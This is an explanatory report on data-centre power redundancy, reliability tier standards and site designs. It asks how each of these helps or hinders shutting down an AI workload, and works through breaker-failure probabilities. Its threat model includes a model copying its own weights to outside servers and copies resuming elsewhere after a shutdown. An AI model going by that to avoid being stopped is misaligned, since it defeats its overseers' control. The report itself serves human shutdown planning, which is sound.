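# Data-centre reliability tiers and the monitoring and shutdown of AI workloads

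## Data centres, reliability tiers and ways to stop an AI workload

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the power, cooling, network and security equipment they depend on. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that the world had between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, most of them small, and that a typical new one could draw about 20 megawatts (MW). Banks, video services and messaging apps run from data centres, as do nearly all large artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which need thousands of specialised chips working in one place. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes AI data centres as purpose-built for training and running models and hosting applications.

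For decades, designers have equipped data centres with spare generators, batteries and second sets of cables so that a blackout or a technician's mistake does not interrupt the computers' work. The same equipment makes it harder to stop that work deliberately, whether for an operator who has seen an AI system misbehave or an official carrying out a government order. It responds to a loss of voltage in the same way whether the loss was accidental or intended. If someone disconnects the building from the grid, the generators start, and if someone opens a breaker on one set of cables, the other set carries the load.

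The industry's vocabulary reflects this priority. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, is revising its rules for data-centre power. Its draft, *prEN 50600-2-2:2026* (2026), requires components to keep working in a "fail-safe mode" if the central control system fails, so that the data centre keeps operating. "Safe" here means that the equipment stays on, whereas engineers who design stop buttons for dangerous machines normally use the word to mean that the machine is off.

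An ordinary software command can end a job even in a data centre with redundant power. Shutdown becomes harder when nobody can reach or trust the software, or when the job has to stay stopped.

### From the grid to the rack

*Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) traces how electricity travels through a large site. The utility delivers it at high voltage (above 100 kilovolts) or medium voltage (commonly 11 to 33 kilovolts), because a higher voltage means a lower current, and the loss in a cable grows with the square of the current. If the supply arrives at high voltage, a substation on the site reduces it to medium voltage. Switchgear, a metal enclosure containing breakers, switches and meters, then distributes the supply to transformers near the computer rooms, which reduce it to low voltage, typically 415 volts in the United States.

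Each of these transformers has a backup generator of matching size, usually diesel and 2 to 3 MW at the largest sites. If the grid supply fails, an automatic transfer switch connects the generator without anyone having to act. Operators commonly keep enough fuel for 24 to 48 hours at full load.

A generator takes about a minute to start and reach full output, and occasionally fails to start at the first attempt. CENELEC's *prEN 50600-1:2026* (2026), the companion draft on general concepts, says equipment will typically shut down if it loses power for more than 20 milliseconds. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the equipment running until the generator takes over. Its rectifier converts alternating current to direct current to charge a bank of batteries, and its inverter converts the batteries' output back to alternating current for the servers, usually within 10 milliseconds. Ontiveros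 and colleagues give five to ten minutes as a common battery life. A UPS also contains a bypass switch, which connects the load directly to the main supply if the UPS develops a fault or needs maintenance, so switching off a UPS does not necessarily switch off the computers it supplies.

Cables or overhead copper bars carry power from the UPS to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. A power path is one complete route by which electricity reaches a rack. In a common layout, each rack has two paths, an A side and a B side, fed by separate UPS systems. Dual-corded servers connect to both sides and can run on either one alone. DatacenterDynamics credits the idea to Ken Brill, who patented it and founded the Uptime Institute, the firm that created the tier system.

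Some large operators put batteries in the rack itself instead. Meta introduced a widely copied rack design that has no central UPS and uses a shelf of lithium batteries to power the servers for a few minutes. Anyone who opens the breakers feeding such a rack has to allow for the servers running on battery for those few minutes.

Emergency power off (EPO) is a switch that disconnects power from a room or a whole building at once. EPI-AP, a training and certification company, says it is meant to remove the risk of electric shock when fire crews or sprinklers put water on live equipment, so it commonly cuts off the UPS systems and generators too. Planners cannot assume that a site has an EPO switch. CENELEC tells designers to follow local rules on the switches and to fit a cover that a person must lift first, but it recommends avoiding them altogether. In the United States, according to EC&M's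 *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, an exception in the electrical code lets a site omit the traditional buttons if it has an approved disconnection plan, qualified staff on hand at all hours and suitable fire protection.

### Cooling, networks and the software in charge

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Pumps and fans push cold air or water past the chips and carry the heat to chillers or cooling towers outside. Pilz and Heim estimate that the computing hardware takes 70 to 90% of a site's power and the cooling most of the rest. CENELEC estimates that computers can typically keep running through a cooling failure of a minute or more. Dense AI hardware has less time before it overheats. ICT Today (2025) reports temperature swings of more than 1°C per second in training clusters.

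Network switches in the racks connect the servers to one another, and optical fibres connect the building to the internet. For AI work, the internal network matters as much as the external one because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually to act as one machine. Most sites also have out-of-band management, a separate network and set of small controllers that let staff reach a server and turn it on or off when the main network or the server's operating system is down.

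The control plane is the software that starts, stops, places and configures computing jobs. A customer who rents servers sends it a request, and it picks the machines. If a server fails, the control plane often restarts the job on another. Like a spare generator, this feature can keep a job running when someone has deliberately tried to stop it.

The two main kinds of AI workload are training and inference. Training produces a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Hardware fails often in a long run, so engineers periodically save a checkpoint, a file containing the weights and the other information needed to resume from that point. After a sudden power cut, the run loses only the work since its last checkpoint. Inference uses a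 finished model to answer requests. Each copy of the model holds the weights in memory and serves many users, and an operator may run copies in several buildings.

An AI system's weights and checkpoints are files, so they can be copied, unlike most industrial machinery with stop controls. Anyone who has copied them can continue the work on similar hardware elsewhere. Shutting down a data centre stops the computation there but does not affect copies of the model in other places.

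### What the four tiers mean

Engineers describe spare equipment with the letter N. *Mission Related* (Traver, 2020), a set of slides on the Uptime Institute's system, defines N as the number of units a site needs. If a site needs ten transformers, N is ten, N+1 is eleven, and 2N is two complete sets, or twenty.

The Uptime Institute's tier standard, published in 1996, sorts data centres into four tiers by how well the layout of their power and cooling withstands maintenance and faults. Each tier includes the requirements of the tiers below it. The definitions here follow Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification*. A capacity component is equipment that supplies power or cooling, such as a generator or a chiller. Distribution means the cables, switchgear and pipes that deliver the power or cooling.

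| Tier | Name | Planned maintenance | Unexpected faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Basic capacity | Staff must shut down the whole site | A capacity or distribution failure will affect the site |
| II | Redundant capacity components | Staff must still shut down the whole site | A capacity failure may affect the site; a distribution failure will |
| III | Concurrently maintainable | Staff can remove any component or path without affecting operations | An equipment failure or operator error can still affect the site |
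| IV | Fault tolerant | As for Tier III | No single equipment failure or broken path affects operations |

The entry for Tier II slightly understates what it offers, since Uptime Institute (2021) says elsewhere that the spare components allow some maintenance without a shutdown. For Tier III, the most important words are "each and every", which Traver extends to valves, fittings and electrical panels, so that a crew can work on a fully dead circuit or a drained pipe while the computers run. He also warns that Tier III does not remove single points of failure. A Tier IV site must respond to a fault automatically, still have N units working after any failure, keep the duplicate systems in physically separate compartments, and cool the equipment without interruption.

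Tier IV specifies results rather than a 2N layout, so a designer may meet it with fewer than two full sets of equipment. A single building can also give different AI workloads different levels of redundancy. ICT Today reports that inference typically gets 2N while training may get only N+1.

Traver's account of human error matters most to anyone planning a shutdown. A Tier IV site must keep running through most staff mistakes, as it does through equipment failures. If opening a breaker by mistake cannot interrupt the computers, an authorised person cannot interrupt them by opening it deliberately. Traver lists as exceptions any use of the emergency power-off (EPO), whether deliberate or accidental, some activations of the fire-suppression system, failure to connect the computers properly, and sabotage. A site can therefore hold the highest rating and still have a switch that shuts everything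 down at once. Whatever the site's rating, a server with one power cord, or with both cords plugged into the same power path, loses power when a single breaker on that path opens.

The grid supply has little effect on a data centre's tier. Uptime Institute regards on-site generation as the only reliable source of power, and Traver classes the loss of the utility supply as an expected event, reserving the word "outage" for the loss of the computers. A second utility feed therefore does not count towards a site's tier. Even a Tier I site has batteries and a generator to withstand disconnection from the grid, which is probably the first shutdown method an outsider would think of.

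Claims to a tier also need checking. The Uptime Institute issues separate certificates for the design documents, the constructed building and its operation by staff, and many owners build to the standard without seeking any certificate. The certificate for a constructed building follows a site visit and live tests, including one in which the assessors cut the power. The institute says that builders execute more than 85% of designs incorrectly. It sells the inspections that would catch those errors, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution, but a certificate for the design documents cannot show how the finished switchgear behaves.

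### Rival standards

Two other schemes use four levels and look interchangeable with the tiers. They are not.

ANSI/TIA-942 is an American standard from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), with levels from Rated-1 to Rated-4. TIA drew on the Uptime Institute's classes for these levels and later dropped the word "tier" to avoid confusion, as Chatsworth Products' *TIA Terminates its "Tier" Terminology Use* recounts. TIA defines Rated-3 and Rated-4 in nearly the same terms as Tiers III and IV, but adds protection against physical events, from "limited" protection at Rated-1 to protection against "almost all" events at Rated-4. The Uptime Institute states the result a site must achieve and lets the designer choose the means. TIA's approach is a predefined checklist, according to Henry Franc, a vice-chair of TIA's cabling committee writing for the manufacturer Belden. TIA (2026)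 has begun an addendum on AI sites, covering dense cabling, electrical systems and liquid cooling, and aims to publish it in mid-2027.

The European series, EN 50600, has four Availability Classes, and a designer selects one each for power supply and distribution, cooling, and telecommunications cabling. The building's overall class can be no higher than the lowest of these. Physical security has separate Protection Classes, which apply to individual rooms and cable routes, and CENELEC rules out a single Protection Class for a whole data centre. Availability Class 3 is stricter than Tier III in one respect, because a single failure must not interrupt a Class 3 power supply, while an equipment failure can still interrupt a Tier III site.

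The three schemes also differ in how they supply the second power cord, so two buildings that both advertise level three may need different switching to cut power to a rack. According to Traver, both paths between the UPS and the computers must be active in a Tier III site. TIA describes a Rated-3 site as one where typically only one path serves the computers at any time. In the European Class 3, CENELEC specifies a battery-backed supply for one cord and a "short-break" supply for the other, which drops out in a failure until a generator takes over.

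None of the schemes covers whether the control plane can stop a particular job, or whether the job would stay stopped. The EN 50600 drafts expressly exclude the choice of computers, their software and its configuration, and the tier and TIA definitions concern the building's infrastructure.

### The availability percentages

Sales literature often gives each tier an uptime percentage, from 99.671% for Tier I to 99.995% for Tier IV. That allows about 29 hours of downtime a year for Tier I and about 26 minutes for Tier IV. Uptime Institute removed all references to "expected downtime per year" from its standard in 2009 and assigns no availability predictions to the tiers, because how people run a site can greatly affect its availability, however good the design. Flexential, which leases data-centre space, still lists a minimum of 99.671% uptime for Tier I in its data sheet *Data center tier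 comparison*.

The summary of Uptime Institute's *Tier Standard* still refers to comparing the "expected availability" of different layouts, so the tiers rank designs without giving an availability figure for any of them.

CENELEC's draft says that infrastructure of Availability Class 3 typically needs an inherent availability of at least 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year. Inherent availability counts only repair time under ideal conditions. CENELEC expects downtime to be ten or more times as long once it includes waiting for parts and staff and restarting the software, so five minutes would become roughly an hour.

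These percentages all measure how rarely the computers go off by accident. A data centre could reach 99.999% whether or not its off switch works.

### Five levels of stop

"Shut it down" can mean at least five different things, and people who agree on the phrase may have different ones in mind.

1. **Refuse new requests.** The service accepts no more work, and requests already in progress run to completion. This suits inference. A training run takes no requests from users, so at this level it simply continues.
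2. **End the job.** The control plane, or someone logged in to the servers, terminates the program. The chips go idle but the machines stay on, and anyone with the right permissions, or an automatic restart rule, can launch the job again.
3. **Isolate the network.** Staff cut the workload's links to the internet, to other servers, or both. Nothing passes over the severed links, though computation may continue behind them. The people watching the workload may also lose their view of it unless their monitoring uses a separate route.
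4. **Remove power.** Staff de-energise every path to the racks, including any batteries downstream of the breakers they open. Computation ends and the contents of working memory vanish. Files on disk survive, and when power returns the servers may start up and resume.
5. **Secure halt.** Staff stop the workload with a latched stop, protect the model weights and the logs, and give an outsider some means of confirming that the workload is off. A latched stop persists after power or software returns, until someone with authority releases it.

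The numbers do not rank the methods by strength. Removing power does not by itself prevent the job from restarting, and it destroys evidence in memory that an orderly shutdown might have saved. Isolating the network can contain a model that is sending data out, but it does not stop a training run that needs nothing from outside. A secure halt may not require a power cut if the people in charge can keep the job from restarting some other way and prove that they have done so.

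Any of these controls can go wrong in two ways. In a failure on demand, someone uses the control and it does not act. In a false trip, the control acts when nobody meant it to. Data-centre engineering concentrates overwhelmingly on preventing false trips, because an accidental shutdown would be a disaster for the owner of a bank's servers. The lifting cover on an EPO switch, for example, guards against accidental shutdowns. For a dangerous AI workload, a failure on demand may be much worse than a false trip, and a measure that reduces one kind of error can easily increase the other.

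If the system that monitors a workload fails, the workload can either stop (fail-closed) or continue unmonitored (fail-open). With a fail-closed design, any fault in the monitor could shut down the workload, so an operator who cares about continuous service will lean towards fail-open unless someone insists on fail-closed.

### The example site

An invented building, called the example site from here on, combines these arrangements. It is not modelled on any real facility, but its parts are ordinary.

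The building has a full load of 30 MW, the top of the 10 to 30 MW range that Ontiveros and colleagues give for wholesale data centres, whose customers rent whole rows of racks. For simplicity, the load is taken to be 30 MW at every stage of the power chain, cooling included. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,840 Nvidia H100s, AI chips from 2022, draws about 25.9 MW, so the example site could hold very roughly 20,000 of them, or fewer newer chips that each draw more power.

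Its equipment is as follows:

- two utility feeds;
- eleven generators of 3 MW each, of which the full load needs ten (N+1);
- two UPS systems, A and B, each able to carry the whole load alone for five minutes (2N);
- dual-corded racks, with one cord on the A side and the other on the B side.

If both utility feeds fail or someone disconnects them, the batteries take the load immediately. The generators need about a minute to take over and the batteries last at least five, which leaves time to retry an engine that fails to start. The site can also run without one of its generators. If someone then switches off UPS A and everything it feeds, the racks run on B. None of these actions would interrupt the AI workload, though each would look decisive to the person taking it.

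This equipment resembles what Ontiveros and colleagues describe as typical of a Rated-3 site, with N+1 generators and 2N from the UPS onwards. But the list is not enough to determine the site's tier, because it leaves out the pipes, valves, panels and cooling units that "each and every" would cover. The two feeds also may not count as independent supplies. If both come from the same grid, CENELEC would not accept the second as a secondary supply, even with its own transformer.

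Three parties share the example site. A landlord owns the building and its power and cooling equipment. A cloud company leases the space, installs its own servers and runs the control plane. An AI developer owns no hardware there and rents the servers from the cloud company to train and run its models. The lease between the landlord and the cloud company is a form of colocation, in which one firm supplies the building, power and cooling and another brings the computers. Pilz and Heim estimate that about 40% of data centres are shared in this way.

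The landlord's engineers can de-energise any row of racks, but because ownership is split, they cannot easily tell from the switch room which job each row is running. The developer's staff know which job is causing concern and can send the control plane a request to end it, but they have no access to the breakers. The cloud company has a record of which servers each customer is using, but it normally has a duty to keep those servers running.

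## Judging an AI site by its tier rating and its actual design

When a landlord describes a building as "Tier III", the claim may be based on a tested facility, on drawings, or on a hall that contractors have since rebuilt. An assessor who wants to know whether anyone could stop an AI workload there has to find out which applies and then inspect the equipment itself, because many AI sites depart from the layouts that the tiers describe.

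### Reading the certificate

An assessor can go through the paperwork in four steps.

1. Identify the standard. A "tier" should refer to the Uptime Institute's scheme and a "Rated" level to TIA-942. Under TIA-942, a site gets separate ratings for architecture, electrical systems, mechanical systems and telecommunications as well as an overall one, according to EPI-AP's *ANSI/TIA-942 Conformity Certification*, so the electrical rating is the one to ask for. The edition matters too, since TIA published a revised version in May 2024, as Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *TIA-942-C Data Center Standard Brings a Host of Changes and Updates* (2024) reports. Some labels belong to neither scheme. The operator Switch markets "Tier 5 Platinum" data centres under a standard of its own, and acknowledges that the Uptime Institute certifies nothing as Tier V. Property analysts also sort places into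 tiers. In McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies*, northern Virginia is a tier 1 hub and Des Moines a tier 2 market, whatever the buildings there are like.
2. Find out which of the Uptime Institute's awards the site holds: design, constructed facility or operations. Under Uptime Institute's *Award Terms and Conditions*, a design award expires after two years and an operations award after one to three, depending on its grade. Under Uptime Institute's *Schedule I-TC* (2021), a commercial data centre in North America gets only a letter at the design stage, and the public listing has to wait until the institute has certified the building.
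3. Check which halls the award covers. Each one names a phase, room, pod or module, and the institute can revoke it if the owner applies it to earlier or later construction. A certificate in the lobby of a large campus may cover a single room.
4. Ask what has changed. An award for a constructed facility lasts only until someone alters the power or cooling components or the distribution paths. Converting a hall for AI often involves exactly that, since operators expand power distribution and substation capacity to feed denser racks, as McKinsey describes.

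The two-year limit on design awards exists because some owners misused them. *Data center design goals and certification of proven achievement are not the same* (Stansberry, 2015) describes a complaint to Nevada's attorney general alleging that ViaWest, a data-centre company, had advertised its Las Vegas site as Tier IV without building it to that standard. The attorney general's office asked the company to respond. The Uptime Institute declined to discuss the case, but its chief operating officer, Julian Kudritzki, wrote in the same article that mismatches between certified designs and installed equipment had been "recklessly misleading to the industry". The institute's public list of certified sites is worth checking, although it includes only sites whose owners agreed to disclosure.

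Suppose the landlord of the example site presents a Tier III design award from June 2024 that names one hall. The award expired in June 2026 and never applied to the rest of the building. If the landlord also has a constructed-facility award for that hall, but electricians have since installed larger panels for the cloud company's AI racks, that award has lapsed too. The assessor would then need current electrical drawings and a walk through the switch rooms to know what feeds the racks today.

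### What a rating leaves out

Even a current tier certificate for the right hall leaves out much of what a shutdown depends on, including staffing. Uptime Institute assesses staff numbers, qualifications and training under a separate operations award, even though in 2021 it attributed more than 70% of downtime to human error. A Tier IV hall could therefore have nobody on the night shift who is qualified to isolate it.

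Uptime Institute's reviewers look at monitoring and automation when they check a design, and TIA (2024) includes monitoring and physical security in the scope of TIA-942. But these requirements concern the building. A system that reports temperatures and breaker positions gives no warning that a model is copying its own weights to an outside server. Uptime's *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard* covers security and access in its operations volume, separately from the tier rating. None of these requirements covers the software that schedules AI jobs.

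The tier system treats the ability to shut down as a hazard. Traver lists operation of the EPO system among the "operational risks" that remain at Tier IV, along with fire protection and malicious interference. An owner can hold the rating with or without an EPO switch. The exception does not require the switch to reach every UPS, or require anyone to test it.

Tier III has one advantage for someone planning a shutdown. If staff can take every component out of service for maintenance, the site must have a way to isolate each one, and it probably has written procedures for doing so. A crew could use the same switches to turn off all the paths at once instead of one at a time. The assessor should ask to see those procedures and find out when staff last used them.

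### Training halls and inference halls

Designers often give training less protection than inference because a training run can resume from its last checkpoint, while an inference outage affects customers immediately. The chief technology officer of InfraPartners, a data-centre builder, writes in TechRadar's *Why AI is re-designing data center architecture* that developers are designing training facilities without backup generators, complex redundancy or high-tier layouts. The executive argues that inference facilities have a stronger case for resilience because people interact with them daily.

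Analysys Mason (2026), a consultancy, reports that backup power can differ between systems in the same building. In countries with reliable grids, clusters of AI chips often run without enough diesel generation for the full computing load, while storage, networking and orchestration systems, which include the control plane, keep their UPS and generators. If someone disconnects the grid at such a site, the chips stop, but the software that restarts jobs keeps running and the checkpoints remain intact, so the workload may resume when the power returns.

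A hall with no UPS or engine generator falls outside the tiers, rather than in a low one, because even Tier I requires both. Uptime Institute clarified the need for on-site generation when it updated its standard in 2018. A site without a certificate may be easier to switch off than a certified one.

Members of the Uptime Institute's network of owners and operators made the opposite case at a meeting in January 2025. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarises the discussion among ten organisations from finance, manufacturing, colocation and healthcare. They worried that if a whole site goes down, the model can be lost and training has to start over. This argument is weak for any run with a usable checkpoint on disk, and O'Neil's summary describes checkpoints as a way to avoid such losses. Their argument about maintenance is stronger, because a checkpoint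 does not replace the computing time lost while a site is off. A site that is not concurrently maintainable could face weeks of downtime or reduced capacity when it has to shut down for required work.

The ten organisations may not be typical of the companies that train the largest models. A bank or manufacturer with a single cluster has nowhere else to run its jobs, while a large cloud company may have several sites. Even so, the members agreed that resilience becomes more critical once a model serves customers.

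In *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, Lawrence (2026), who directs research at the Uptime Institute, blames the race between OpenAI, Google, Meta and others for the idea that training sites can do without concurrent maintainability or even backup power. Lawrence expects most builders to reject this idea, arguing that computers cost so much more than the equipment that powers them that leaving them idle is worse than paying for redundancy. Lawrence cites Applied Digital, which lost more than $60 million of cryptocurrency production in early 2024 through outages at sites without redundant power. Neither the Uptime Institute nor InfraPartners is a neutral source, since the Uptime Institute earns money by certifying redundant designs and InfraPartners has a commercial interest in buildings that go up quickly.

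McKinsey reports that many new AI-ready data centres follow full 2N designs. It links this largely to the revenue at stake in inference, which it expects to exceed half of AI computing by 2030, so its finding does not rule out lean training halls. Neither McKinsey nor the other sources say how many sites of each kind exist. McKinsey also estimates that about 70% of new core campuses combine inference with general computing, often in separate buildings or halls. The assessor therefore has to ask about each hall, because the owner's name and the word "training" are poor guides to its redundancy.

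### Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta

In Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud business, gives an unusually direct account of a lean design, the Fairwater data centre near Atlanta. He writes that a highly available grid supply lets Microsoft forgo on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution for its "GPU fleet", meaning the AI chips. He describes the site as capable of "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99% availability (about 53 minutes of downtime a year) at the cost of 99.9% availability (nearly nine hours). This is Microsoft's estimate of what the site can do, and the post includes no record of actual outages.

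Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that the computers there can draw 636 MW, more than twenty times the full load of the example site. It lists QTS as the builder, Microsoft as the tenant and OpenAI as a likely user. If that is right, one of the largest AI data centres has the same split between landlord, cloud company and AI developer as the example site.

Fairwater's chips look much easier to turn off than those at the example site, because they have no generator or second cord to keep them running if the grid supply is cut. But Guthrie's exemption applies only to the chips, and the post does not specify what backs up the storage, the network or the control plane. The site also has energy storage to smooth out fluctuations in demand. Guthrie does not give its size, so anyone relying on a utility disconnection would need to find out whether it can power the chips,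 and for how long.

Training runs need power smoothing because thousands of chips speed up and slow down together. McKinsey estimates that their power draw can rise or fall by 30 to 60% within milliseconds. Microsoft smooths the draw partly with software that runs supplementary work when activity drops. At a site with such software, a steady electricity meter reading is poor evidence that a training run is still going, and ending the run may not lower the reading straight away.

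The work might also continue elsewhere after Atlanta is turned off. Microsoft has connected the site to an earlier Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and to other AI sites, so that it can allocate workloads among them. Lawrence calls distributed resilience a "non-starter" for training with current model designs, because the processors have to exchange data with very little delay. The two accounts are compatible, because a run that spans two sites may stall if either goes off, but staff could restart it from a checkpoint at any connected site with enough free chips.

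### Campuses that generate their own power

Other developers are building power stations next to their computers, often because the local grid cannot supply them soon enough. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*, reports that the tracking firm Cleanview found that 30% of planned data-centre capacity will use power built directly by developers. Most of these developers are turning to natural gas. Fewer campuses depend mainly on their own power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 such projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts (GW) of announced capacity.

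The power station may be hard to see from the computer halls. The law firm Troutman (2026) explains that an off-grid data centre can get its electricity from a nearby site over private lines, and that some developers have considered a limited grid connection for emergencies. A different company may own the generators. McKinsey cites New APR Energy, which is deploying mobile gas turbines to supply more than 100 MW to a US hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud operators. The people who run the computers may then have no authority over the turbines.

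The number of machines also varies widely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that Google is deploying 930 MW of off-grid gas turbines at a campus in Armstrong County. Anthropic and Meta have signed deals for 300 to 500 MW of gas engines that produce half a megawatt each. A deal of that size involves 600 to 1,000 engines, compared with eleven generators at the example site, so stopping a handful of the engines would barely reduce the supply.

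Lawrence expects operators of large self-powered sites to install spare generating capacity, partly because they can sell some of it to the grid. The plant's owner then has a reason to keep the engines running after the computers have stopped.

On-site power plants also have their own backups. Axios reports that in July 2026 the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia went down for 24 hours and the site ran on diesel generators. That was an accident, but if someone had stopped the turbines to shut down the computers, the generators could have kept the computers running.

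A site that uses the grid may still have enough generation to run without it. Texas requires developers seeking new or expanded connections above 75 MW to tell their utility about backup generators that cannot export power and can serve at least half of the site's demand. Willkie (2025), another law firm, explains that the state's grid operator can rely on this capacity when issuing emergency orders. An assessor can use the disclosure to see what could keep the computers running after a disconnection. The example site, at 30 MW, would be too small for the rule to apply.

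### Reliability targets and damaged equipment

The same fluctuations that Microsoft tries to smooth are wearing out equipment at other sites. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts in the United States and Europe. Several described broken cranks on small gas engines. One person said turbines at Colossus, the Memphis data centre of the AI company xAI, had developed cracks, and that batteries now help reduce the strain on them. Operators elsewhere have sometimes had to replace smoothing batteries within months or even weeks.

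Customers still demand high reliability. Microsoft requires 99.999% from a planned 2.67 GW campus in West Texas, according to the chief executive of Joulent, which is developing it with Chevron. The developers allowed extra time for engineering and moved the start of power delivery from 2027 to 2028. The Texas target allows a tenth of the downtime of the Atlanta figure, so Microsoft can want quite different designs at different sites.

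Actual uptime may be far lower. A person involved in financing data centres told Malik that some had uptime closer to 80%, which would mean about 73 days offline over a full year. This claim comes from a single unnamed source, and the article does not identify the sites, so it makes serious trouble plausible but does not establish how common it is.

Frequent breakdowns do not make a site easier to stop on purpose, because a turbine that fails at random may run perfectly on the day someone needs it off. The damage does make the design drawings less trustworthy, since the owner may have added batteries next to the turbines or left worn batteries in service. Either would change how long the computers run after a disconnection. A recent discharge test is better evidence of that time than the battery life printed in the design documents.

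### Four types of site

The table reduces these designs to four types, and a real campus may contain more than one. A power source counts as independent here if it could run the AI chips, even for a few minutes, after the others had stopped. Two feeds from the same grid therefore count as one source, and so does a set of generators. The example site belongs in the second row if its landlord can show that the building meets Tier III.

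| Site type | Independent power sources for the chips | Who controls them | What makes stopping easier | What makes stopping harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean training | 1 (the grid), or 2 if on-site storage can carry the chips | The utility controls the feed; the site operator controls the switchgear and any storage | The chips have no generators and may have only one cord | Control software with its own backup can restart the job when power returns, or another site can resume it |
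| Tier III leased hall | 3: grid, generators and UPS batteries | The utility controls the feed; the landlord controls the rest | Staff have a way to isolate every component | The remaining paths carry the load, and the landlord cannot easily tell which racks run which job |
| Fault-tolerant inference | 3: grid, generators and UPS batteries, with enough spare equipment to survive any single fault | The utility controls the feed; the owner or landlord controls the rest | The operator can refuse new requests without touching the power | Equipment responds automatically to a disconnection, and copies of the model at other sites may take over the traffic |
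| Self-powered campus | Typically 2 to 4: gas plant or fuel cells, batteries, and sometimes diesel generators or a grid link | The campus developer or a separate energy company; a utility only if there is a grid link | The plant's operator can cut the main supply without involving a utility | An outsider may have no utility feed to cut, the plant may have hundreds of engines, and backup generators may start when it stops |

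## Calculating how redundancy affects supply and shutdown

A second power path keeps one fault from turning off the racks, but cutting the power then requires opening both paths. For a single row of racks, this drawback is small compared with the benefit. Extra breakers can remove most of the drawback if they do not all fail for the same reason.

### Two formulas for the same paths

Each power path to a row of racks at the example site has a probability p of failing by accident in a fixed period, such as a year. We assume that nobody repairs a path before the period ends and that the paths fail independently, so a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. The row loses its supply only if every path fails, so with n paths the probability of losing supply is pⁿ. If p is 0.01, this probability is 1% with one path and 0.01% with two.

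Now suppose staff try to cut the power by opening one breaker on each of the n paths. Let q be the probability that a breaker stays closed when it should open. All n breakers open with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. One closed breaker is enough to keep the row running, so the cut fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.01, that is 1% with one path and 1.99% with two. The second figure is slightly below 2% because adding the two probabilities would count twice the case in which both breakers stick. When q is small, the probability of failure is roughly nq.

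The second path therefore makes an accidental loss of supply a hundred times less likely and a failed cut about twice as likely. A third path would reduce the probability of an accidental loss to one in a million and raise that of a failed cut to 2.97%.

An attempt to shut down the whole building is more likely to fail. A 30 MW load at 415 volts draws too much current for a single breaker, so suppose that each side of the example site has ten, each able to feed a tenth of the load. Staff must then open 20 breakers, and the probability that at least one sticks is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. In about nine in ten such cases, only one would stick, leaving up to 3 MW of equipment running. Someone could restart a training run on the chips that still had power, and an inference service might continue with less capacity.

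### Four breakers instead of two

In the single-row example, a second breaker can be added in series with the first on each path, so that opening either one interrupts the path. A path then stays live only if both its breakers stick, which has probability q², or 0.0001. The cut fails if either path stays live, so its probability of failure is 1 − (1 − q²)², or about 0.02%, roughly a hundredth of the probability with one breaker per path.

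The extra breakers also create more chances for a false trip. Suppose each breaker has a probability s = 0.001 of tripping falsely during the period. With two breakers in series, a path trips falsely with probability 1 − (1 − s)², or about 0.2%, which is about twice the probability for one breaker. The racks then run on the other path with no backup. They lose power only if both paths trip, and the probability of this is about 4 in a million, compared with 1 in a million when each path has one breaker. A single path with a single breaker is less reliable than two paths with two breakers each, both at shutting down and at maintaining supply. Its probability of failure on demand is 1%, and its false-trip probability is 1,000 in a million.

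Kaufmann, Grouchko and Cruon (1977) analyse the same arrangement using four relays in *Mathematical Models for the Study of the Reliability of Systems*. Counting pairs of failures explains the figures. The current can keep flowing if both switches on path A or both on path B are stuck, which gives 2q². False trips can interrupt it if they affect one switch on each path, and there are four such pairs, giving 4s².

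If an electrician permanently connects the two paths between their first and second breakers, the two counts swap. The probability of a failed cut doubles to 0.04%, and that of a complete false trip halves to 2 in a million. Such a connection looks like a harmless improvement on a drawing, so anyone relying on the 0.02% figure has to check for it.

### Moore and Shannon's relays

The idea of building a reliable switch from unreliable ones goes back to Moore and Shannon's *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (1956). They proved that enough relays, which are electrically operated switches, can be arranged to make a circuit as reliable as desired, however unreliable each relay is. In *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?*, Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues describe the method as replacing one relay with a network of identical ones.

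Later studies account for the two opposite ways a switch can fail, stuck open or stuck closed. Kaufmann and colleagues show that a designer with only two switches has to trade one kind of failure against the other. Two in parallel help if most failures leave the circuit open, and two in series help if most leave it closed. *Reliability Analysis of Component Level Redundant Topologies* (2020), which compares designs for electronic current limiters, uses a figure of 98% for the share of thyristor failures that are short circuits. A thyristor is a type of semiconductor switch, and one that has short-circuited keeps conducting even when signalled to turn off, so a site that relies on thyristors to cut the power has good reason to put another switch in series. Sharifi and Taghipour (2021), in *Optimizing a redundancy allocation problem with open-circuit and short-circuit failure modes*, extend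 the problem to larger systems in which both components and whole subsystems can fail either way.

Kaufmann and colleagues also derive a minimum number of switches for any pair of targets. If F is the highest acceptable probability of a false trip and D is the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand, the number of switches must be at least (log F ÷ log s) × (log D ÷ log q). For the targets that the four breakers meet, 4 in a million and 0.02%, this is about 3.3. Three such breakers could not meet both targets in any arrangement, so four is the minimum.

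### Two-out-of-three voting

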